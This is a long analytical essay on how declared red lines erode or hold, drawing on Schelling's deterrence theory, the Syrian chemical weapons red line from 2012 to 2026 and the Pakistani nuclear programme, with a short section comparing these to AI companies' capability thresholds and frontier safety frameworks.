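# How declared red lines eroded or held in diplomacy, climate policy and arms control, and what the record means for AI

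## What a declared red line is and how one can erode

A red line is a publicly declared limit, with a stated or implied consequence for anyone who crosses it. Governments set red lines for other countries' weapons programmes, treaty members set them for their own arsenals and emissions, and in recent years AI companies have set them for their own products. "Line in the sand" is the older expression for the same idea, and "red line" took on its current political meaning only in the 1970s. *Political 'red lines'* (2024), from the German broadcaster DW, cites a count in which only two American presidents before Barack Obama used the phrase, while Obama used it 11 times.

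Declaring a limit is easier than keeping it in force. Some declared limits have held for decades, while others have lost their practical force within about a year, sometimes with no change to their wording. This loss of force is erosion, and examining the parts of a red line separately helps show where it begins.

### The parts of a red line

Two invented towns, Upton and Lowford, share a lake. Upton pumps water from it to irrigate fields. Lowford's wells depend on the same water, so Lowford's council announces that Upton must not drain the lake far enough to dry out the wells. The council adds that Lowford will stop selling electricity to Upton if the depth at Lowford's pier falls below four metres.

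The limit is the harm that Lowford wants to rule out, which is dry wells. The measure is how anyone can tell whether the red line has been crossed, here the depth at the pier. The threshold is the depth at which it counts as crossed, four metres. The measure does not always track the limit. The wells might be fine at 3.8 metres after a wet spring but fail at 4.5 in a bad year. People who set red lines prefer things they can count, and this can mislead them. In Cold War debates, people focused on the nuclear balance and treaty loopholes and neglected what the Soviets were trying to achieve. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, sees a similar preference for tangible indicators in the search for red lines on Iran.

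Somebody then has to judge whether the line has been crossed. In Lowford the harbourmaster reads the gauge, which is awkward because the harbourmaster works for the town that would have to act on a bad reading. The next part is the consequence, which in Lowford is the power cut. In real politics the consequence is often vague. Anne Holper, a conflict researcher whom DW interviewed, says this is because leaders declare the line to deter others and don't want to impose the penalty, yet have to if someone crosses. The last part, and the easiest to forget, is the rule for changing the line. Lowford's council never said who may move the four-metre mark, by what vote or on what evidence.

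As it stands, Lowford has threatened an adversary. In *Crossing the Red Line*, Robinson, Diehl and Pack (2014) analyse red lines as deterrent threats like this one. They point out that such a threat can protect the declarer's own territory, somebody else's territory, or people whose own government might use chemical weapons on them.

Suppose that both towns sign a pact to keep the lake above four metres. The line is now a shared target, and the towns that would have to punish a breach also pump water from the lake. If Upton instead promises, without being threatened, to switch off its own pumps at four metres, the line is a self-imposed limit. Upton's council pumps the water, reads the gauge, decides what the reading means and bears the loss if it stops pumping. The limits on global warming are shared targets, an AI company's pledge to halt is self-imposed, and Obama's warning to Syria over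 chemical weapons was a threat. The best-known theory of red lines is about threats, so applying it to shared targets and self-imposed limits takes some care.

### Why conspicuous lines are easier to defend

Much of that theory comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he discusses why armies did not use gas on each other in the Second World War; Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints the passages at length. A 1925 treaty had outlawed gas, but Schelling thought the treaty only supplied a rule that both sides could choose to keep for fear of retaliation in kind. The rule was usable because it was simple. Enemies at war can't negotiate details, so each has to guess what restraint the other will recognise. Both can guess "no gas", but a rule allowing some gas would have to specify whether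 it could be used only against soldiers, only by the defending side or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been more sensible or fairer, but neither side had any reason to expect the other to choose the same one.

Schelling made the same argument about nuclear weapons. Using none is a clear limit, but if ten are acceptable, there is no obvious reason to stop there rather than at eleven or a hundred. Once a commander has used one on a uniquely important target, the second target looks almost as compelling as the first.

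A defensible red line sits at a boundary everyone already recognizes, such as the difference between none and some, a river, or a national border. Even a line of latitude can work, because although it is arbitrary, it is on everyone's map. The boundary doesn't have to reflect a physical difference. A one-kiloton nuclear bomb has about the force of a thousand tons of conventional explosive dropped in a single attack, but if everyone expects the first use of a nuclear weapon to increase the danger, everyone will hesitate to be first. This expectation also strengthens over time. Schelling thought that American restraint in the Korean War had set the precedent for later restraint, and that using the bomb there would have made it look like any other weapon.

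Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), looked back on six decades in which no nuclear weapon was used in war. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called thermonuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals, and hardly anyone thought this extravagant. Schelling allowed that the outcome might have been "stunning good fortune". Nuclear weapons have now gone unused in war for more than eighty years. This is the standard example of a conspicuous line that held, but it isn't a clean test of the theory, because the likely consequence of crossing the line was also uniquely frightening.

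Lowford could also have chosen a conspicuous line, such as no pumping at all. Four metres is less conspicuous because nothing special happens to the lake at that point, so Upton can reasonably ask why 3.95 would be much worse.

### Salami tactics

Upton's question is an opening for salami tactics, advancing in steps each too small to provoke the stated consequence. The name goes back at least to the late 1940s and the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted of getting rival parties to cut off their own members "like slices of salami" (Maass 2021, *Salami Tactics*).

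Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the same 1966 book, says children invented this tactic. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with both feet in, then stands up, since no more of the child is in the water than before. The child then wades around at the same depth, goes a little deeper, and before long the parent is shouting not to swim out of sight. A state can do the same by sending a patrol across a border. If the patrol meets resistance, the state can say it was lost. If it doesn't, it has set a precedent, and the next patrol goes further. This works best where there is no sharp step between a minor trespass and a major one. Slantchev's lecture notes, *Credible Commitments*, describe how the Soviet Union could have taken West Berlin this way. A division moves up to calm a border clash, the corridor to the city is closed in the name of sovereignty, and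 East Germany offers to feed the stranded population, all without an obvious invasion for the West to answer.

In Maass's model, a rival accepts a small loss when retaliating would hurt it more than losing the present and future influence it could expect to save. To use invented figures for the lake, each five centimetres that Upton takes costs Lowford £2,000 in well repairs, and the power cut would cost Lowford £10,000 in lost sales. No single slice is worth a response, but after six Lowford has lost £12,000. Had the council known at the start that all six were coming, and that a power cut would prevent them, it would have acted at once. The defender's response therefore depends heavily on what it expects next, so the slicer benefits from insisting that the current slice is the last. Maass adds that the tactic appeals most when each step is easy to take, hard to reverse and opens the way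 to more.

Testing a limit in small steps can also go wrong. Schelling's example is Cuba, where the Soviets kept increasing the pressure for a long time, apparently unaware that the United States would tolerate only so much. A defender known to overreact occasionally may be harder to wear down this way than one who is always reasonable.

Western arms deliveries to Ukraine illustrate both the tactic and the dispute over what it proves. Russia issued nuclear warnings from the start of its full-scale invasion in 2022. Western governments sent heavier weapons one category at a time, and by September 2024 Ukraine was using Western tanks, F-16 fighters and American ATACMS missiles. Gould-Davies argues in *Putin Has No Red Lines* that the warnings were bluffs. Ukrainian forces retook the city of Kherson six weeks after Vladimir Putin declared it part of Russia, and Gould-Davies concludes that Russia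 has no fixed set of acts it won't tolerate, but weighs the risks of its options at each moment. DePetris (2024), in *The claim that Russia doesn't possess any solid red lines*, calls it irresponsible to assume that there is no risk of escalation. The Biden administration took that risk seriously and tried to avoid a direct war between NATO and Russia while arming Ukraine, which suggests that Russia's core line, against NATO's own forces joining the fight, did deter. The gradual deliveries are also some evidence of this, because a government that thought the threats empty would have had less reason to go slowly, although training and short stocks slowed deliveries too.

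### Four weaknesses

The political scientist Dan Altman describes a crisis more as a search for gaps in a red line than as a test of nerve, with the challenger looking for something it can take in a single move without openly crossing the line. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that four weaknesses make a red line especially vulnerable to such moves.

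- An arbitrary line sits at a point much like the points on either side of it, as four metres does.
- An imprecise line leaves people unsure where it runs: "Upton must not lower the lake too much." In 2021 the American envoy for Iran warned against nuclear advances that got "too close for comfort", a phrase that Brewer and Miller (2021) quote in *A Redline for Iran?* while urging Washington to decide which advances it would really threaten force to prevent.
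- A line that is hard to verify lets a breach go unseen. Upton pumps at night, from a shore that Lowford can't see.
- An incomplete line leaves open another way to the same result. Upton stops pumping and dams the stream that feeds the lake.

Fixing one weakness in a red line can create another. Lowford can make an imprecise line precise by naming a number, but the number will probably be arbitrary. A total ban on pumping would be both precise and conspicuous, but Upton needs the water and would resist a ban much harder.

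Altman's statistical evidence is about territory. Two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, meaning an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. That supports the idea that challengers look for gaps. It gives less support to the idea of slicing as a long campaign, because repeated small grabs by one state from the same neighbour have been rare over that period, with Germany in the 1930s among the few cases. A flaw in a line also doesn't prove that the flaw caused the breach, since a determined Upton might have drained the lake past any mark.

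### Routes of erosion

A red line's credibility is how likely others think the stated consequence is. Audience costs are the penalty a leader faces at home for making a public threat and then backing down, and researchers disagree about how large they are. Both give a declarer who doesn't want to act a reason not to admit it. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers, 2022) notes that an adversary can simply ignore a red line, which leaves the declarer with a problem.

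The plainest outcome is non-enforcement. The gauge reads 3.7 metres, Lowford's council acknowledges it, and the power stays on. Everyone can see what happened.

Redefinition is harder to spot. The council rewrites the line, or announces that it had always meant three metres in a dry year, so conduct that used to cross the line no longer does. On the forum LessWrong, David Manheim criticises AI red lines that lack enforcement by telling an old joke about the managers of a reservoir that is running dry. They keep moving the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down by five feet and call it "restructuring the baseline". Changing the measure has the same effect and is even less noticeable. The announced limit is still four metres, but the harbourmaster now reports a yearly average or has moved the gauge to a deeper part of the lake.

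A red line can erode through an official finding that no one crossed it, even if its wording and the way it is measured stay the same. In the lake example, the harbourmaster rules that evaporation lowered the water, so Upton has not crossed the line. In March 2024 President Joe Biden warned Israel against a ground offensive in the Gazan city of Rafah and called it a red line. When Israeli forces moved in, the White House found that this was not a "major ground operation" and therefore, DW reports, that Israel had not crossed the line. A count of acknowledged breaches will miss cases like this one.

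Finally, a line can expire, if the council set it for five years and lets it lapse, or the council can withdraw it. Schelling points out that a commitment its maker could cancel by announcement would have been worthless from the start, and that getting out of a commitment usually raises doubt about the maker's other commitments. After the Berlin Wall went up, American officials argued that nobody had violated their essential rights in the city, but they did not fully persuade people.

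An agreement can include a relaxation condition, which is set in advance and permits a looser limit once it is met. The two towns, for example, might have agreed at the outset that the mark drops to three and a half metres once Lowford has dug deeper wells. A town that then uses the lower mark is keeping to the agreement, so the change is not erosion.

### The same questions for AI

AI red lines come in all three kinds. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* examines a proposal for states to deter one another from dangerous AI development by threatening sabotage, and finds its red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for shared international limits, reports agreement across its workshops on six areas of concern, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power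 Jurisdictions* (2026). Developers publish frontier safety frameworks, policies stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or halts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) places such limits in a tradition that includes arms control and humanitarian law. The trigger levels, called capability thresholds, are harder to measure than a water level. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Smokey this is not Nam or already over the red line* adds that progress comes from many small improvements. This is Schelling's continuous gradation, and it can happen without anyone trying to erode the line. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*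 (2025) recommends a safety margin: if self-replication is the red line, the trigger should sit several levels of capability before it. A margin does not settle who judges the risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that developers leave words such as "catastrophe" undefined and so decide for themselves how much risk, including how many deaths, is acceptable.

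## The Syrian chemical weapons red line

President Obama drew a red line against the use of chemical weapons in Syria, and American officials reworded it several times before the attack that made it famous. The threat of force then led to a disarmament deal that removed more than a thousand tonnes of chemicals from the country. Responsibility for punishing any further use passed to the UN Security Council, where Russia blocked action. Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using gas, and Obama's successor bombed them for it twice. The case is usually told as plain non-enforcement, in which Assad crossed the line and Obama did nothing, but that account leaves out most of these events.

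### An unscripted answer

On 20 August 2012, in the second year of Syria's civil war, a reporter asked Obama whether he envisioned using the US military there, if only to keep the chemical weapons safe. A month earlier, a Syrian foreign ministry spokesman had made remarks that many took as the first confirmation that Syria had such weapons. US officials were worried about unsecured weapons as well as gas attacks, and Arms Control Today reported that the military had finished its initial planning for securing the weapons if Assad's government collapsed.

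Obama said he had not ordered military engagement so far, but that seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons "moving around" or being used would cross "a red line for us". Either would change his calculus, he said, and bring "enormous consequences". *Obama's Blurry Red Line* (Farley, 2013), a FactCheck.org analysis, sets out the full exchange.

This was an imprecise line in Altman's sense. Nobody knew how many weapons made "a whole bunch", or whether an army convoy taking shells to a safer depot counted as moving them around. The consequence was vaguer still, since a president can change a calculation without ordering a military strike. Reporters soon simplified the answer to mean that any use of chemical weapons would cross the line, as ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013) pointed out a year later.

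Obama seems to have improvised the phrase "red line". Baker and colleagues reported in *Off-the-Cuff Obama Line Put U.S. in Bind on Syria* (*The New York Times*, 2013) that advisers had wanted to frighten Assad without committing the president to any particular response, and that the phrase surprised some of them. One official told them Obama had been thinking of an attack with mass casualties, and that this nuance had got lost. But the warning itself was deliberate. Obama had said in July that Syria would be held to account for using chemical weapons, and the White House kept repeating "red line" afterwards.

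### Small attacks and a rising standard of proof

In early December 2012, after intelligence reports that Syrian troops were preparing chemical weapons, Obama warned Assad that using them would have consequences, but this time he did not mention moving them.

Reports of attacks followed. In late December, activists said poison gas had been used in the city of Homs. In March 2013, some two dozen people died at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, in an attack that the government and the rebels blamed on each other. Another attack was reported in April at Saraqeb, in the north-west. All of these attacks were small, and outside investigators could not easily reach the sites.

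On 25 April the White House wrote to Senators John McCain and Carl Levin that American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the regime had used sarin, a nerve agent, on a small scale. It also restated the red line as the use of chemical weapons or their transfer to terrorist groups. This version dropped the earlier phrase "a whole bunch", so on paper a single shell was enough to cross the line, and narrowed "moving around" to transfers to terrorists.

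The same letter made the line harder to trigger. It said that intelligence assessments alone were not enough given recent experience, a phrase widely understood to mean the false reports of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. An official told reporters that day that the line was crossed "when we firmly establish" that someone had used the weapons, and that the president wanted "credible, corroborated" facts. Obama had not set a standard of proof in August. Asking for more proof was defensible after Iraq, but it also gave a government that did not want to act a reason to wait, and nobody outside that government could say when the proof would be sufficient.

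The White House decided on 13 June that the evidence was sufficient. Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser, announced "high confidence" that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons, including sarin, several times in the past year, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. Rhodes noted that Obama had said the use of such weapons would change his calculus, and that it had. The result was military aid to the rebels, which officials privately described as small arms and ammunition. Obama had literally kept his word about the calculus, but it is harder to see the "enormous consequences" in that aid. Assad had also learned roughly what response a small sarin attack would bring.

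### Ghouta

On 21 August 2013, a year and a day after Obama's answer, rockets carrying sarin hit rebel-held Damascus suburbs in the Ghouta area. It was the deadliest chemical attack since Saddam Hussein gassed the Kurds of Halabja in 1988. The American government counted 1,429 dead, at least 426 of them children. British intelligence said at least 350 had died, and the French could confirm 281 deaths from videos. Even the lowest figure was far higher than the toll of any chemical attack that spring. In one of the fullest accounts, from early 2017, the Century Foundation, an American think tank, put the amount of sarin at less than half a ton.

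UN inspectors who were already in Damascus to examine the earlier reports confirmed in September that the rockets had carried sarin, but their mandate did not cover who had fired them. The White House published its own assessment on 30 August. In *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Toomas H. Ilves of Estonia* (2013), Obama said it showed "with high confidence" that the Syrian regime was responsible for well over 1,000 deaths.

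Assad had crossed the line under every version of its wording, and most people expected American strikes within days. But the military options were poor. A strike heavy enough to destabilize the regime might weaken its control of its arsenal, while a light one would let Assad boast of having survived it. Derek Chollet, then an assistant secretary of defense, later said that air strikes would have eliminated at most 25 to 30 per cent of the chemicals.

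Political support for a strike was also weak. On 29 August the British House of Commons voted against military action by 285 to 272, and the prime minister, David Cameron, said Britain would not take part. France was ready to send aircraft and Turkey wanted a long campaign, but most of NATO stayed silent and the Arab League would not call for strikes. In a Reuters poll taken just after the attack, 60 per cent of Americans opposed intervention and 9 per cent supported it. On 31 August Obama announced that he wanted to strike Syria but would ask Congress first.

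This turn hurt France most. President François Hollande had declared a similar line a week after Obama's, and French pilots were preparing to fly when Obama telephoned to say that he was going to Congress. France would not attack alone. Lewis and Tertrais (2017), in *The Thick Red Line*, describe how the United States, France and Britain had spent years trying to coordinate their warnings to Assad, and then responded to Ghouta in disarray. They argue that, whether or not the American policy was wise, Washington bungled its execution and did unnecessary harm to its relations with Paris. This seems right, and it applies to more than France, because when several governments declare a line together, one that changes its mind also decides for the others.

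The administration lobbied hard, holding classified briefings for about 185 members of Congress, according to a White House transcript kept by the American Presidency Project. The Senate moved slowly towards approval, but the House looked impossible to win over, and Secretary of State John Kerry resorted to promising that the strikes would be "unbelievably small".

Meanwhile, Obama changed his account of whose line it was. "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line," he said in Stockholm on 4 September, pointing to the treaty banning chemical weapons and to a 2003 act of Congress on Syria. Farley grants that the world had long condemned these weapons. But neither the treaty nor the act authorised one country to use force against a violator, and Obama had been answering a question about force in August 2012. In April, a White House official had also told reporters that the president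 "is the one who laid down that marker". The Stockholm version prohibited the same conduct but implied that all countries shared responsibility for enforcing the line.

### The deal

On 9 September a reporter in London asked Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said that Assad could hand over "every single bit of his chemical weapons" within a week, but wasn't about to. By Kerry's account, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, phoned him within an hour and a half to say this was a really good idea. Obama and Vladimir Putin had already discussed something similar in St Petersburg, so the proposal was less accidental than it looked. Obama postponed the strikes, and Congress never had to vote on them.

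Kerry and Lavrov agreed on a framework in Geneva on 14 September. In that day's *Weekly Address* (2013), Obama credited the diplomatic opening partly to "the credible threat of U.S. military force". Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans making, holding and using these weapons. On 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which made the deal binding.

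On paper, the resolution's red line was much better than Obama's. It covered "any use of chemical weapons by anyone" in Syria, rather than a vague "whole bunch", as well as unauthorised transfers and other breaches of the deal. The Council decided to respond to violations by imposing "measures under Chapter VII" of the UN Charter, which allows sanctions and, in the last resort, military force. But it still had to choose the measures by a further vote, and Russia, Assad's main protector among the great powers, could veto any of them, so enforcement depended on Russia's willingness to punish its ally.

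### What left Syria, and what stayed

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It also declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, supervised the removal of the chemicals during a civil war, and the last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals shipped out that year and all 27 declared production facilities have been destroyed.

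The OPCW could certify only the destruction of the chemical weapons that Assad's government had declared, but people on social media took its certification to mean that Syria had none left. Inspectors have reported 26 issues with the Syrian declaration since 2014, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

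### Chlorine

On 11 April 2014, while Syria's declared stockpile was still being removed from the country, activists in the village of Kafr Zita reported that a helicopter had dropped poison gas. Many similar reports followed from the surrounding region. The weapon was a barrel bomb (a metal drum of explosives) with chlorine canisters added.

Chlorine has ordinary uses, such as purifying water and making plastics, and the OPCW had not treated it as part of the Syrian programme. A country can keep as much of it as its industry needs, but dropping it on people breaks the convention and was plainly covered by "any use" in Resolution 2118. In Altman's terms, the disarmament half of the deal was incomplete because it removed one means of gassing people but left Syria with another.

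The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in late April, and reports of attacks fell sharply until August, when they rose again. In September the mission announced "compelling confirmation" that someone had used a toxic chemical systematically and repeatedly. Like the UN inspectors at Ghouta, it had no mandate to identify the attacker. The Security Council created a body with that mandate, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, in August 2015, but the new body took another year to name anyone. It eventually blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State for an attack with mustard gas.

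The breach was now acknowledged, and the Council's own investigators had identified who was responsible. Britain and France drafted a fairly mild resolution that would sanction named officials and units and ban helicopter sales to the Syrian government. Russia, which had voted for Resolution 2118 and for the investigators' mandate, now questioned the investigators' competence and called sanctions "categorically unacceptable". Russia and China vetoed the draft in February 2017. Their veto removed the stated consequence of the 2013 line without changing its wording.

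The Century Foundation found the chlorine attacks hard to explain. If Assad had approved them, it saw an "irrational exercise in authoritarian machismo" with no discernible strategic purpose, and if he hadn't, he was losing control of his own forces. The attacks are less puzzling if read as salami tactics, since each could terrify a village but was unlikely to revive the threat of American air strikes. One source sympathetic to the opposition counted about 130 government chlorine attacks in two years and only around seventy deaths. The lull while inspectors were organising also fits this reading, although nobody has shown what Assad intended.

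### Sarin again, and two rounds of strikes

In early 2017 the Century Foundation wrote that, if the Syrian regime had illegally kept part of its chemical stockpile, it had not yet dared to use it. That soon stopped being true. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, and chlorine between those dates. On 4 April sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun.

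Three days later the United States, now under Donald Trump, fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the planes had flown from. Almost exactly a year later, chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus, and American, British and French forces hit three sites that they linked to the chemical programme. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, covers both responses in a single line. They usually get about that little attention compared with the strike that Obama called off.

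The 2017 and 2018 strikes show what military enforcement of the red line achieved. The 2017 strike did not prevent the 2018 chemical attack on Douma. No sarin attack on the scale of Khan Shaykhun followed the 2018 strikes, but Assad was by then winning the war and had less need of gas, so it is hard to credit the strikes with much of the change. The United States accused Syria of another chlorine attack in May 2019 but did not respond with strikes.

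Enforcement through institutions was slow. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which had just blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack, and the mechanism ended. In June 2018 members of the convention gave the OPCW its own team to identify perpetrators. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open questions, and Syria completed none of the steps. In April 2021, almost eight years after Ghouta, the member states suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty, a penalty that Newsday reports no member had received before.

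### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Israel immediately bombed targets in Syria, including what it described as leftover chemical weapons, which it wanted to keep from radicals. The new government let in inspectors, who began work in March 2025. They had 26 declared locations to cover, and the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme.

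Inspectors found a concealed remnant of the old programme. Buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after someone reported them to inspectors, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In May 2026, after a break caused by the regional war, a team visiting undeclared sites found dozens of bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. A Syrian official put the number of munitions at more than 70, according to The National (2026), and said searchers had also found raw ingredients for sarin, as well as hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces were known to have used in making it. Some of the rockets were the type fired at Ghouta. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that a British diplomat told the Security Council the discovery disproved the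 Assad government's repeated claim to have no active chemical programme after 2014.

Syria amended its declaration in June 2026, adding a production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, and empty munitions. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's treaty rights. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council on 3 September (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026, meeting transcript). The bombs contained no gas, but this was the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014.

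The work was still going on in late November. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency, says the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, announced that a team had identified what it believed to be more production or weapons equipment earlier that month. At the same conference, a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to the agency's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). The case may never be fully resolved. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he doesn't expect a 100 per cent accurate declaration.

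### Did the threat work?

Defenders of the 2013 deal argue that the strikes it replaced might have destroyed a quarter of the arsenal, whereas the deal removed nearly all of it without a war. Chollet calls this an "ugly win". Kerry argued that turning the Russians down would have left a weakened regime with large stocks that the Islamic State might have seized. Obama worried that Assad would survive a strike and then claim to have defied the United States.

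Critics answer that Assad survived anyway. The OPCW needed his government's help to find and move the chemicals, so Washington had to stop talking about removing him while the work went on, and his supporters felt safer. He then gassed people for years. Leon Panetta, Obama's former defense secretary, thought the United States had to keep its word once it had drawn the line. Panetta and others also say the episode damaged American credibility well beyond Syria.

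On the weapons themselves, the defenders have the better case, and the 2026 finds strengthen it more than they weaken it. The finds prove that Assad cheated, but what he hid looks small so far beside the 1,300 tonnes he gave up. The collapse of his government in 2024 was the kind of event Kerry had feared. The disappearance of 75 cylinders is bad enough, but if the original arsenal had still been in the country, the new authorities, the Israeli air force and armed groups would have been racing to reach hundreds of tonnes of nerve agent and mustard gas.

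The critics are right that the deal failed to stop the use of gas. But a strike in 2013 would not necessarily have done better, since gas attacks continued after the strike of 2017. The United States could also have combined strikes with diplomacy. *Critical Junctures in United States Policy toward Syria* (Yacoubian 2017), a study for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum based on interviews with about 20 former officials and ten outside experts, suggests that limited strikes followed at once by intensive diplomacy might have reduced the killing. Yacoubian acknowledges that this is speculation, and the interviewees did not agree on any step that would definitely have helped. A strike might have made Assad more willing to negotiate, but it might also have ended Russia's interest in brokering a deal and so prevented the disarmament.

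The Obama administration failed to deter Syria from using chemical weapons, but within a few weeks it partly succeeded in making Syria give them up. This result is odd because scholars generally think it easier to deter someone from acting than to make them give up something they already have. In *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2020), Bowen, Knopf and Moran reject what they call the "resolve plus bombs" formula, the belief that coercion works if the threatener has the firepower and looks determined to use it. They argue that coercion also depends on what the target wants and what it expects to get by complying.

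Assad had reasons to ignore Obama's red line before the Ghouta attack. He was fighting for survival, with rebels in the suburbs of the capital, and gas was one way to drive them out. Holding back offered him little in return, because Obama had been calling on him to step aside since August 2011. By September 2013, Obama was threatening specific air strikes, which Assad could avoid by giving up his chemical arsenal. He could stay in power without it, and his Russian ally was telling him to accept the deal. He therefore had good reason to hand over enough to prevent the strikes. But the deal did not make gas less useful against the rebels, and he kept some sarin and turned to chlorine.

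## Limits set on the Pakistani and Iranian nuclear programmes

Assad already had chemical weapons when Obama drew his red line. Pakistan and Iran did not yet have nuclear weapons when the United States set limits on their programmes, so the United States had to choose a point on the way to a bomb and forbid them to pass it.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for a bomb, and the same centrifuges can do both. A red line can forbid all enrichment, enrichment above a set percentage, a stockpile above a set weight, a finished bomb or a test explosion. Governments have set most of these limits for Pakistan or Iran since the late 1970s. Pakistan now has well over a hundred warheads. Iran passed one enrichment limit after another,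 though no one has detected it building a bomb, and Israel and the United States went to war with it in 2025 and again in 2026.

### Five per cent

Jimmy Carter's administration suspended aid to Pakistan in 1979, as a law called the Symington amendment required, after discovering an enrichment plant at Kahuta. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration persuaded Congress to exempt Pakistan from the law, and Congress approved $3.2 billion in aid over six years.

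In 1982 Reagan warned Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that aid would end if Pakistan took specific steps, such as assembling or testing a nuclear device, but these steps did not include enriching uranium. By the summer of 1984 American officials expected the enrichment plant at Kahuta to produce enough material for a stockpile of weapons. Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich above 5 per cent, and the Reagan administration wanted this in writing.

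It also had to decide what to threaten if Zia went higher. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, publishes declassified papers from the debate over the wording. The Pentagon preferred to say that a breach would have "the gravest impact". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) wanted to say outright that aid would end. Its director, Kenneth Adelman, warned Reagan that Congress would stop aid if Pakistan stockpiled weapons, and that vaguer wording might lead Zia to expect it to continue.

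Reagan wrote to Zia on 12 September 1984 that enrichment above 5 per cent would have "the same significance" as the steps they had already discussed, and the same implications for the security relationship. Zia could work out those implications, but because Reagan did not spell them out, the White House remained free to do nothing. The letter was private, although the press had the story within six weeks.

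Zia's reply in November denied any plan to build a bomb and did not mention the 5 per cent limit. White House staff wanted to press him for verifiable limits, and State and Defense department officials considered sending a tough reply and delaying notification to Congress of a missile sale. Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, thought Zia's earlier promise had left them "in good shape". Officials' papers from that month wrongly gave the limit as 3 per cent. In March 1985 the administration told Congress it would sell Pakistan 500 Sidewinder missiles.

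Pakistan broke the limit. In June 1986 Adelman wrote that Zia had "lied to us again", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) reports that in August 1987 Armacost told Zia in person that enrichment at Kahuta had passed 90 per cent, and that Zia laughed this off and then said the Americans would have to accept his word. Aid continued, so the limit went unenforced, for most of the period out of public view.

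### What "possess" meant

In Congress, Senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn proposed in March 1984 to ban military sales to Pakistan unless the president certified that it neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear device, and was not acquiring the parts for one. Republicans, who controlled the Senate, replaced this with a softer version named after Larry Pressler, a Republican senator and one of its sponsors. In *The Making of Pressler Amendment*, Pressler recalls that the Reagan administration asked for the law and supported it because it made the exemption from the Symington amendment easier for Congress to accept.

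Under the final text, which Reagan signed in August 1985, Pakistan could receive aid or arms in a given year only if the president certified that the country "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would "reduce significantly the risk" of its possessing one. The text no longer included the word "developing". Pressler expected that no president would be able to certify the second condition, but presidents certified it every year until 1989.

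American intelligence assessments grew more alarming over the same years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016), analysts judged in 1985 that Pakistan probably had a workable bomb design and was a year or two away from being able to produce enough material for a bomb. A 1986 memorandum from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency stated that Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for one or more devices. That October, Reagan certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. A week later, a newspaper story, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, reported that Pakistan had enriched uranium to 93.5 per cent and was "two screwdriver turns" from a bomb.

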